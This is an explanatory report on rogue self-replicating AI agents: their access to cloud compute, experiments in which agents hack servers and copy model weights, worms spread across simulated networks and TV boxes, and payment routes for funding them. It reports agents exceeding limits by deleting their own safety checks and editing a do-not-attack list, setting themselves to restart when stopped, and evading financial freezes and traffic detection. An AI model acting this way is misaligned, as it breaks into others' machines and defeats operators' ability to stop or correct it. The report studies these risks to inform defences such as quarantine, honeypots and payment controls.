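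### Can cloud companies keep rogue agents out?

That debate was about whether governments and companies could stop rogue agents from getting legitimate computing power. Those who thought so argued that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. They also argued that the more work the agents did, the more machines they would need and the easier they would be to find.

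The size of the largest models supports this argument. One participant assumed a model that takes up five terabytes when compressed. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least eight such machines. Another participant assumed a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 machines, or 160 processors, which would cost about $7,700 a day at an assumed $2 an hour per processor. Few new customers place orders that large, so a cloud company could reasonably ask for the customer's identity.

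However, the machines would not need the very fast connections found in specialised AI data centres. In the second example, each machine passes on about 32 kilobytes for every token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes), so an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Even at half that speed, the machines would use roughly a fifth to a quarter of their computing power. This is inefficient but workable, so the agent could rent from many more companies.

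The sceptics also suggested that agents could get processors by paying people to buy them in shops, or by setting up fake AI companies to order them. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might attract business by checking customers less closely. Agents could also work in dozens or hundreds of separate groups to avoid losing everything when investigators found one.

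If legitimate companies refused every agent without a human owner, agents that might otherwise have paid for computing could have more reason to steal it or to use companies that don't ask who their customers are. This is a stronger objection to banning such agents than to checking who rents 160 processors.

The two sides partly agreed. The participant who most doubted that anyone could shut rogue agents down completely still expected governments to be able to keep them off most of the world's processors. A population of agents confined to a few careless suppliers would pay more, grow more slowly and depend on companies that investigators could watch closely.

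This holds only while agents need very large models. An agent that does well enough with a model that fits on a single machine would look like thousands of other small customers. Checks on customers who rent large machines would not catch file-copying agents.

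## Hijacked servers and home devices

An agent that breaks into a machine doesn't need an account with a hosting company or a way to pay for one. The machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity, usually without knowing that the agent is using them. Customer checks and account closures therefore do nothing to stop an agent that runs its own model entirely on hijacked machines.

Such an agent still has to find machines with a weakness it can exploit. At least some of them must be powerful enough to run its model, and it must be able to move the model between machines over the network. A file-copying agent gains less from breaking in, because it no longer needs a hosting company but still relies on a model provider for every decision.

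In 2026, three research groups tested parts of self-replication onto hijacked machines, using computers they had set up for the purpose. There is less evidence from outside such experiments. Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that year, but Anthropic reports that none of them copied itself elsewhere.

### Copying a model to a new server

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran more than 1,000 trials for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May. In a typical trial, an agent on one machine had to break into another, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the model. The target machine ran a website with one planted security flaw. Palisade counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests.

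Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 trials in which it did not refuse the task, or 81%. It could not copy its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on company servers, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in only 9 of its 47 trials at the same task, or 19%. A lineage that Opus started this way would therefore become much less capable after the first copy.

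Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model that needed only one data-centre graphics processor, installed a working copy of its own weights in 16 of 48 trials (33%). It took full control of the target in 28 trials and copied the weights across in 27 of those, but failed to get the copy running in 11. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 of its trials but ended with a working copy in only six. Installing a model was harder than breaking in for some agents, but this obstacle is disappearing quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of trials, and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later.

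Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The experiment shows that such a chain is possible, but if every hop had the same 33% chance of success as the main trials, only about one chain in 27 would get that far.

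The researchers deliberately made the targets weak, with no firewall or intrusion detection and with login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. They also told each agent which machine to attack and made sure the machine could run the model. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors, but their experiment did not test this search.

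### A worm that shares processors

Most computers cannot run a capable model, but an agent can still use them if it has a better machine elsewhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that does this. Its copies on machines with powerful graphics processors run an open-weight model, and its copies on weaker machines send requests to that model and act on the replies.

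The researchers released the worm into a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras. Five of the machines stood in for computers with graphics processors. Each of 15 runs started with one agent and lasted seven days, with no human help. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

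Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and the most common cause of failure was faulty code written by the agent. Failures slowed the worm but didn't stop it, since other copies could try the same machine again. Once an agent had control, it started a working copy 88% of the time. It used installation tools that the researchers had written because agents kept making mistakes when installing everything themselves. Each new copy inherited the tools, so a person would have to supply them only once.

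Guan and colleagues had too few graphics processors to equip every simulated network, so they ran the model on a shared pool of 30 outside the networks. The worm therefore did not have to find its own computing power in these runs. In a separate test, they gave agents administrator access to machines with real graphics processors. The agents got a model running there in 22 of 32 attempts, and in 30 of the 32 they could start an ordinary copy, which relied on a model elsewhere. Both parts of the design worked, but no run showed a population of copies running entirely on hijacked processors.

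The simulated network also favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach every other machine, and nobody was defending them. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. It would probably take longer in a real company, where it would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. Guan and colleagues expect faster processors and more efficient models to shorten these times.

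### Television boxes

Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked in October whether agents could run without data-centre processors. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion weights, so each box ran a piece of it.

In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that the 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that needed 300 replies of 200 tokens each to take over another device would spend almost two days writing them. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect each copy to take a day or more.

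In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman placed an agent in a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Models small enough to run on cheap devices failed to complete the sequence, but Zhou and Freeman estimate from past progress that such models could match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

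Two other results suggest that small models could cope with unfamiliar devices. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, success at this kind of setup rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Such notes could let a population improve without any change to its weights, although defenders could also find and read them.

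Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. The instructions matter little if the concern is that a person might release such an agent on purpose. The missing login matters more, because it meant the agents didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes their results an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Still, a break-in is plausible, since ordinary malware has already taken over more than two million cheap devices, most of them television boxes.

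Saxton then tested a model with one billion weights on the computer that controls his lights, giving it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. The model followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one very small model proves little, but a replicator would have to avoid such mistakes through hundreds of steps.

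The three experiments leave different parts of the process untested:

| Step | Palisade | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a machine | Researchers named the target | Tested, but every machine was vulnerable | Tested among eight emulated devices |
| Breaking in | Tested on one simple flaw at a time | Tested on many known weaknesses | Not needed |
| Running a model there | Tested on suitable hardware | Tested separately from the spread | Tested on emulated devices |
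| Copying onward | One chain of three hops across real networks | Up to seven generations | All eight devices in four of five trials |

Agents have now done each of these things at least once, so it would be unwise to assume that any of them will remain too difficult. None of the experiments shows how often an agent would find a suitable machine on the open internet, or how long its copies would last once someone started looking for them.

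### Graphics processors as hubs

In a population like the one Guan and colleagues built, machines with graphics processors are hubs, because a copy on a camera or an office computer can do nothing useful unless it can reach one. Such a population resembles the networks of plants and pollinators, in which losing the best-connected species did the most damage.

The number of hubs also limits how many copies can work at the same time. In the experiment, each graphics processor handled roughly three to six requests at once, depending on the type. If 60 copies sent requests at the same time, they would need 10 to 20 processors to avoid waiting. If copies spread to ordinary machines faster than they find hubs, they wait longer for answers as their number grows.

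Defenders would have to find nearly all the hubs to stop the population completely, because requests move to another hub when one fails. If five hubs supported a population and defenders had an independent 80% chance of finding each, they would find all five only about a third of the time. But finding four would still slow the spread and give defenders more time, because every copy would have to wait for the one remaining hub.

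Owners have good reasons to watch these machines, because the processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each and an agent that uses one heavily leaves less capacity for the owner's work. This lost capacity is a warning sign, as are requests from many unrelated machines, but a busy research group with many users could miss both.

There are also many possible hubs. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. This estimate doesn't show how many an agent could take over, because large cloud companies and AI developers own many of them, and most of those are probably better protected than the machines in the experiments. Palisade's researchers note that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, but they expect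 that share to grow.

Home devices avoid the need for hubs but provide very little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a network of two million infected devices would have about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 processors (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). At $2 an hour per H100, an agent could rent the same computing power for about $1,900 a day. Home devices would therefore appeal mainly to an agent that could not rent or steal anything better.

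An agent can also replace its hubs with an outside model. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using keys to commercial models that it might find on the machines it entered, but they note that a future worm could use them. That worm would no longer need graphics processors, but the model provider could see its requests and cut it off.

### Where the weights come from

A copy that runs its own model must either take the weights from the machine that made it or download them from a public repository. In most of Palisade's successful trials, the agents copied the weights directly. In some, they noticed that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often.

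A repository could require an account for large downloads, limit downloads per account, or look for the same model going to many unrelated addresses. These measures would affect only agents that use the repository, which is useful to them but not essential. An agent that already has the weights can pass them on itself, and popular models also exist in many private copies. Removing a model from the repository would therefore mostly inconvenience honest users.

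How long it takes to move the weights directly depends on the size of the file and the slowest connection along the way. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a 20-gigabyte file takes 160 seconds over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. A file of that size can hold a model with 40 billion weights at half a byte each, while a model with 500 billion weights can fill a terabyte.

| Connection | 20 GB of weights | 1 TB of weights |
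|---|---|---|
| Home upload at 20 megabits per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 days 15 hours |
| Server at 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |

These times assume the agent has the whole connection to itself. Neither file would delay an agent for long between servers. Sending a terabyte between homes would occupy a connection for most of a week, and the household would probably notice. Sending the smaller file would take much less time than a group of television boxes would need to plan and carry out the next copy.

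Small models are easier to copy unnoticed because there is less data to send. An agent that limited itself to one megabit a second, so that nobody noticed a slow connection, could send 20 gigabytes in about 44 hours. That might double the time it needs for each copy. A terabyte would take about three months at the same speed.

### Looking for large transfers

Palisade lists several signs that a model is spreading: large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new programs that serve a model, and machines that scan the network. With its largest model, the agents had to move about 119 gigabytes for each copy.

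These signs are hard to use in a data centre because engineers who work with AI move large models and start model servers every day. The agents in Palisade's trials also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a rule that matched one copy might miss the next. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Palisade cites a 2024 industry report in which companies typically needed ten days to detect an intrusion. At the pace of the three-hop test, a single chain could pass through nearly 270 machines in ten days if it never failed or ran out of targets.

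An agent copying itself is easier to detect on home networks. Television boxes often download 20 gigabytes, which is only a few hours of high-resolution video, but they rarely need to upload that much, especially to a television box in another home. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers could detect such traffic. A provider can see the amount of data and both addresses even if the agent encrypts the contents.

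Defenders also have more time to act. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one device would become two million in about nine weeks. A provider that needed ten days to investigate would face about ten times as many infected devices as at the start, which is serious but still leaves room for a response.

Providers would miss some transfers. Data that moves between two devices in the same home never reaches the provider's network. An agent could also download the weights from a public repository of AI models, which would look much like any other download, although few television boxes would normally contact one. Backups, security cameras and people who share large video files would cause false alarms, so a provider would need more than one sign before cutting anyone off.

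### Quarantine by internet providers

Zhou and Freeman propose that providers quarantine customers who have infected devices. A provider could block most of a customer's traffic until somebody removes or resets the device, while still allowing access to emergency services and cleanup instructions. A milder version would block only the connections the agent needs.

An agent cannot switch off a block that operates outside the machines it controls. This matters because Guan and colleagues saw agents remove restrictions from their own software. Some agents took a machine off the researchers' list of machines the worm must not attack, so that they could enter it. Others deleted a safety check that stopped new copies from starting. The worm stayed inside the laboratory because the controls that confined it ran on computers it could not reach.

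Quarantine also lets the internet provider alert owners who would otherwise do nothing, since few would know that their television box was running part of a language model. The provider can also remove many hosts at once without needing access to any of them.

Quarantine can cut off customers because of a device they cannot identify, and a cheap box with no security updates can become infected again the day after they reset it. Replacing the box may be the only lasting remedy. A provider that pays for support calls and loses angry customers has little reason to be strict, especially if most of the harm falls on other providers' customers. Many providers would also have to take part. A quarantine in one country would protect its neighbours from infected devices there, but would leave devices elsewhere running.

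Quarantine works less well for servers than for home devices. A company may depend on an infected server, and the server's normal traffic may include transfers that would look suspicious coming from a home. The company's security staff can judge better than its internet provider what to disconnect.

### Decoys, divided networks and patches

A honeypot is a decoy machine that has no legitimate users, so any attempt to enter it is suspicious. An agent that explores a network has to try many machines, which gives honeypots many chances to catch it. If each machine it tried had a one-in-20 chance of being a decoy that it couldn't recognise, it would have a 64% chance of trying at least one decoy in 20 attempts.

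A decoy that looked like a server with graphics processors could be especially useful. Such machines are scarce and valuable to an agent, and if the decoy became a hub, weaker copies would reveal their locations by sending it requests. None of the three experiments included decoys, so nobody knows how well these agents would recognise them. Copies that share information, as those in Guan and colleagues' worm did, could also warn one another once one of them had recognised a decoy.

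Companies can also segment a network, so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs. Segmentation leaves each copy with fewer targets and can separate ordinary machines from those with graphics processors. The simulated company's network was not segmented, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Segmentation has to be strict to cut copies off from their model. In the experiment, each copy passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine. Such a chain could cross several segments through any connections left open. At home, people can put smart devices on a separate guest network, but few are likely to.

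Patching, or installing updates that fix security flaws, worked well against older worms because each carried a fixed set of attacks. An agent can try something else when one attack fails. Updates also would not fix many of the weaknesses in the simulated network, such as default passwords, reused passwords and badly chosen settings.

Defenders have little time to respond to new flaws. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. Agents that could consult published information about the flaws took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. AI also speeds up the discovery of flaws that nobody has patched. In September, the security company Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls. The team says it found the flaw and wrote the first working attack with AI help in about two days,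 then needed another week to build the worm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Patching still helps, because each failed attempt to enter a machine slows an agent down and gives defenders another chance to notice it. Defenders can also use similar agents to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before attackers find them. Owners of off-brand television boxes often can't patch them, because nobody has written an update.

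Copies are harder to remove if the agent has learned something that makes reinfection easy, such as a password. In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, agents found administrator passwords that the researchers had packaged with the worm by mistake, and the worm spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand but overlooked one, which still had the passwords and took over much of the network again. In two other runs, agents had set their machine to restart them if anyone stopped them. A clean-up that leaves the old passwords and settings in place may therefore have to be repeated if even one copy survives.

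## Money and payment systems

An agent that rents servers and pays for its model must earn at least as much as it spends, or find someone else to pay. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a day. (R stands for revenue here, not the reproduction number.) C_op is what the agent spends over the same period. It includes the cost of running the model (C_inf), other paid tools (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), payment fees (C_tx) and repeating failed attempts (C_retry).

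An agent that only breaks even can keep running but can't fund new copies, because each copy costs money to set up and run until it earns its own income. An agent with savings can run at a loss until the savings run out.

Agents that run entirely on hijacked machines may need no money, so controls on money can stop only agents that buy something.

### What an agent costs to run

Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026. The example below adds a $5-a-month server and assumed figures for the other costs.

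| Cost | Dollars per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model (C_inf) | 24.00 | $1 an hour, all day |
| Server (C_cloud) | 0.17 | $5 a month |
| Tools and payment fees (C_tool and C_tx) | 1.00 | Assumed |
| Failed attempts (C_retry) | 4.80 | Assumed to add a fifth to the model bill |
| Total (C_op) | 29.97 | |

This agent needs about $30 a day, or $900 a month, and spends 96% of that on the model. It could save far more by using the model less often than by finding a cheaper server. An agent that needed the 160 rented processors from the earlier cloud example, at $7,700 a day, would have to earn about 257 times as much.

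### What agents have earned

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post and $29 a day, almost enough to pay for the agent in the example. But one week's earnings don't show that the income would last, and readers have little use for thousands of such posts.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) was a longer trial and went worse. It gave six agents fixed budgets and treated running out of money as death. The agents' first income was $5, earned around day 85, while the researchers were still subsidising them. One agent had spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes and going back to sleep. Websites blocked several of the agents' attempts to earn money, and one audience dismissed their posts as "slop". People had to open the agents' accounts because the agents could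 not obtain an identity or a wallet themselves.

The best-known attempt to build a self-supporting agent is Automaton, which Conway Research launched in February 2026, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026). Each agent creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to pay for servers and models on a cloud service that doesn't require a human account. As its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks. At zero it stops, a rule that the description of Conway Research's *Automaton* states as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A successful agent can rent a server for a copy and put money in the copy's wallet.

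Conway Research calls Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence, but the project's description contains no earnings figures. An article written in the name of a similar agent said the agent had about $7.61 after more than 160 turns. *The Graveyard*, from a separate project with the same rule called build or die, lists 66 agents that have stopped. Most ran out of money, though users shut some down early. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't show what share of all agents fail.

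Spending money has been easier for agents than earning it. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent rented a server with Bitcoin, started a copy of itself there and bought the copy access to a model, without a person approving any payment. The company that sold the access confirmed the purchase and said it was the first such purchase it had documented.

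*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates a population of servers that pay for their own leases and copies, with and without income. The servers share freely licensed videos and follow fixed financial rules for when to extend a lease and when to buy a copy. A lump sum of €10,000 produced 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, the population stayed between 40 and 80 servers over 510 days, while 268 new ones started and 190 expired. The researchers assumed the income, so the simulation doesn't show that anybody would pay for the service. All the servers were rented from one marketplace, which could have ended the population by refusing to serve it.

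Each server inherited its parent's setting for how much money to keep in reserve, with small random changes. Servers that kept less multiplied faster when income was high. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected servers that kept more to survive better when income paused, but they survived no better, so selection favoured servers that kept less.

### Whether agents can do paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

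A higher success rate greatly lowers the payment an agent needs to break even. Suppose each attempt takes a full day, costs $30 and earns money only if it succeeds. With a 2.5% success rate, a project would have to pay $1,200 for the agent to break even on average. At 41.3%, about $73 would be enough.

Real agents would do worse than this. Claude Fable 5.2 probably costs much more to run than the $1 an hour in the example, and Anthropic can close the account of an agent that uses it. Agents in the index also receive their projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, win their trust and get paid. An agent that disappointed nearly six clients in ten would soon have bad reviews. Qu and colleagues point out that no thorough benchmark measures revenue and running costs together, so even a high score doesn't show that an agent would make a profit.

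### Competition from lawful agents

Some people expect lawful competition to keep rogue agents poor. A company with a profitable agent can legally start more copies of it, and so can its rivals. The copies compete for the same customers, which lowers the price of their work, and for the same computing power, which may raise its cost, until little profit is left for anyone. Companies can also use the strongest models and buy computing power in bulk, while a rogue agent would probably have to use a weaker model and pay more for computing power.

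In the example above, a lawful agent costs $30 a day. If competition lowered the price of a day's work to $33, a rogue agent that paid 20% more for everything would spend $36 and lose $3 a day. Savings of $900 would cover its losses for 300 days, but it could not afford to make copies.

The argument is weaker for agents that steal. If the same agent used a stolen key to a model, its costs would fall to about $1.40 a day until the owner cancelled the key. Lawful companies also don't compete for the proceeds of fraud, although human criminals with AI tools do. Prices also take time to fall, and each new generation of models opens up kinds of work with few established competitors. Competition is therefore likely to hold back rogue agents that pay for what they use, and to make theft more attractive to the rest.

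Even if competition worked, it would select for agents that earn money, and those agents could still be harmful. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* raises this objection to Automaton. Automaton's rules forbid an agent to cause harm or deceive people, even to survive, but COAI Research expects an agent that is about to run out of money to interpret those rules in its own favor. It also argues that customers' preferences would restrain agents less if most customers were other agents. COAI Research thinks current versions of Automaton probably can't do serious harm.

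### How researchers found the banks behind spam

The best evidence on cutting off an online business's money comes from email spam. Around 2010, most spammers advertised online shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, for a commission of 30 to 50% of each sale. Organisations called affiliate programmes ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) investigated which of the services behind a sale advertised by spam would be hardest for the sellers to replace. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, partly from security companies and partly from infected computers they were monitoring. Their software visited almost 15 million of these, recorded which companies supplied the domain names and servers, and grouped similar shops together. The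 researchers traced the shops to 45 affiliate programmes, which used 69,002 domain names.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. They ordered only goods they could legally buy, such as herbal products and software they already had a licence for. The card payments showed which bank each seller used. Banks approved payment for 76 of the 120 orders, 56 went through completely and 49 arrived.

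| Service | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One Russian company registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month for a server, or $5 per thousand hacked machines |
| Banking | Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus fees and withheld income |

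A few companies handled most of the sellers' domain registrations and banking. A seller could replace a domain in minutes, but a new bank account needed approval from a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Even the quickest middlemen took at least five days, and they withheld part of the seller's income in case of trouble. There were thousands of banks, but few would knowingly take such customers.

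Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after the study, and many programmes changed banks in that time. Of the nine they name, six moved to banks already on the list. The other three, all pharmacy programmes, moved to the only new bank. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse card payments to banks on such a list for certain kinds of goods. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

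The researchers did not buy from every shop, so the 95% figure assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this, with only two exceptions. The study left out pornography and gambling, which are also common in spam.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Card companies and brand owners soon put the idea into practice. In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and raised its fines. In November, owners of medicine and software brands began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which told the banks to act or face fines.

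In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The researchers then looked at what each programme did after it stopped using an account:

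| Next outcome | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks much more often, but the share of accounts followed by no further successful orders was nearly the same with or without a complaint. Among pharmacies, this share was 13% after a complaint and 18% otherwise. Among software sellers, it was 38% after a complaint and 18% otherwise, though only 16 software accounts drew complaints. A forced move was still expensive, because banks typically held back 10% of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days, and a seller that lost its account often lost this money too. McCoy and colleagues estimate that many programmes had more than $1 million at stake.

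The software campaign did more damage than one would expect from the numbers because one large manufacturer targeted every programme and then every new account. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint within weeks. In November 2011, one programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and about a week later a forum member wrote that all the programmes had closed. The campaign against pharmacies was less complete but still did damage, and in March 2012 an advertiser complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

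The sellers that survived found several ways to adapt:

- **Screening out investigators.** Some pharmacies phoned new customers, asked for scans of identity documents or refused cards from banks that investigators had used. This cost them real customers as well. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders still went through after a programme began asking for photo identification.
- **Dropping the complainant's products.** Only the owner of a brand could complain about fakes of it. Two software programmes stopped selling one manufacturer's products and kept their bank accounts, and some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions.
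- **Disguising payments.** In 2010, about 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% had a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency.
- **Using other ways to pay.** Sellers tried PayPal, Western Union, bank transfers and Bitcoin. By all accounts this failed for the software sellers.

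Similar pressure worked against services that knock websites offline for a fee. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) found that action against these services' payment accounts limited what they could do and made accepting payments riskier.

The spam sellers' shift to Bitcoin failed because their customers didn't use it. Rogue agents would face the same difficulty if they sold to the public, because ordinary customers still expect to pay by card. But an agent doesn't need the public to use cryptocurrency if it can find a few clients who do, and some companies now accept it as payment for servers and models. Blocking card payments would therefore reduce what most agents could earn, without necessarily stopping them from spending what they already have.

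### Following a payment

If a client pays an agent $100 for work and the agent spends $30 of it on a day's running costs, the payment system used for each transaction determines who can interfere with it.

To receive the $100 by card, the agent needs an account with a bank or payment processor, which will ask who the seller is. If the bank considers the agent a risky customer, it might charge a 10% fee and hold back another 10% for months, leaving $80. The client can also dispute the payment long after the work is done. To spend the money, the agent needs a card, and the bank that issued it can decline any purchase in seconds. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) notes that card checkouts and account sign-ups are designed for human customers, who can, for example, type in a code sent to a phone. An agent can get around much of this if a person lends it an account.

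A **stablecoin** is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to ordinary money, usually one dollar. The client can send 100 of them straight to the agent's wallet, which is little more than a secret cryptographic key. No bank has to approve the transfer, but anyone can see it on the blockchain, a public ledger.

As Qu and colleagues write, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the protocol. But Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can each block an address from moving their tokens. An agent whose address was blocked would still have the wallet's key but could not spend those tokens.

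A freeze does most damage to agents with savings, and an agent needs savings to copy itself. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, a server with the default setting started a copy only if it would still have 90 days of its own costs in reserve, and even the least cautious setting required 81 days. For the agent that costs $30 a day, a 90-day reserve is $2,700. A freeze on that money would leave the agent unable to cover those three months of costs or pay for a copy.

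Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it. The people who run the network could refuse to process a payment, but one willing participant is enough to let it through. An agent could therefore exchange its stablecoins for Bitcoin as soon as it received them. A freeze that takes days to arrange would catch only what the agent had not yet exchanged. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that software can use decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain carry out trades and loans, without opening an account. The agent would pay trading fees and risk a fall in Bitcoin's price.

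| | Card | Stablecoin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the payment | Either bank, the card network or the seller | The seller, or the issuer by blocking an address | The seller |
| Who can freeze the agent's money | The bank or payment processor | The issuer | Nobody, while the agent holds its own key |
| Who can trace the payment | The banks and the card network | Anyone | Anyone |
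| Who can reverse it | The customer's bank | Usually nobody | Nobody |

### Tracing a family of agents

Cryptocurrency payments are hard to block but easy to trace. If a parent agent sends money to its copy, the public ledger permanently links their wallets. In the EternalSeedBox simulation, servers about to expire also sent their remaining money to the richest server they knew of, which would create more links. An investigator who identified one wallet could often follow these links to the rest of the family. Agents can hide the links by moving money through many addresses or trading one token for another, but each step incurs fees and can leave new traces.

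Qu and colleagues describe several ways that copies could handle their money, and each has a weakness. If copies share one wallet, a single freeze can cut them all off. Copies with separate wallets would survive the loss of one, but somebody has to fund each new wallet. If the copies pass part of their profits to the person who created them, the payments may lead investigators to that person.

Somebody usually wants to turn the tokens into ordinary money eventually, and most people do this at an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for dollars or other currencies. Large exchanges in most countries have to identify their customers, and they can freeze tokens that customers deposit. An agent may never need an exchange if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency, but the suppliers probably need one because they have to pay for electricity and staff in ordinary money. An exchange that recognised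 an agent's payments to a hosting company could ask the company about them, much as card networks questioned the banks that processed payments for goods advertised by spam.

Suppliers would have their own reason to be careful if they risked being left with frozen tokens. Freezing tokens would work best if exchanges and issuers acted on the same information. Visa could fine any bank in its network, but no single organisation has such power over everyone who accepts Bitcoin.

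### Payment systems for agents

Companies are building payment systems for AI agents. Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for an online service with stablecoins. When the program makes a request, the service replies that it requires payment, the program sends a signed payment, and the service delivers what the program asked for. The program needs a funded wallet but no account with the service.

Google's AP2 has a user sign a digital record of what an agent may buy, which the agent then shows to the seller. The record helps the seller confirm that the customer authorised the purchase, and gives both sides evidence if they later disagree.

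AP2 would be more useful than x402 for controlling rogue agents because it connects a purchase to somebody who approved it. An agent with no such person behind it would find x402 easier to use. However, x402 payments in stablecoins can still be frozen, and a seller can check the paying address against a list of known agents before delivering anything. If most sellers used a few companies to process these payments, those companies would be well placed to do the checking, as the banks were with spam.

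### Know Your Agent

Proposals called "Know Your Agent" would extend know-your-customer checks to software, so that a business could identify an agent, who was responsible for it and what it was allowed to do. Gong lists the idea alongside rules on legal liability and on when an agent must hand a decision to a person. The aim is to let agents do more business safely by limiting what they can do and keeping a record of it.

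Agents can already register an identity on a blockchain, and Conway Research says each Automaton does so under a standard called ERC-8004. This registration can show a seller that an agent is the same one they dealt with before. It doesn't by itself show that a person is accountable for the agent, and an agent with a bad reputation could register again under a new name.

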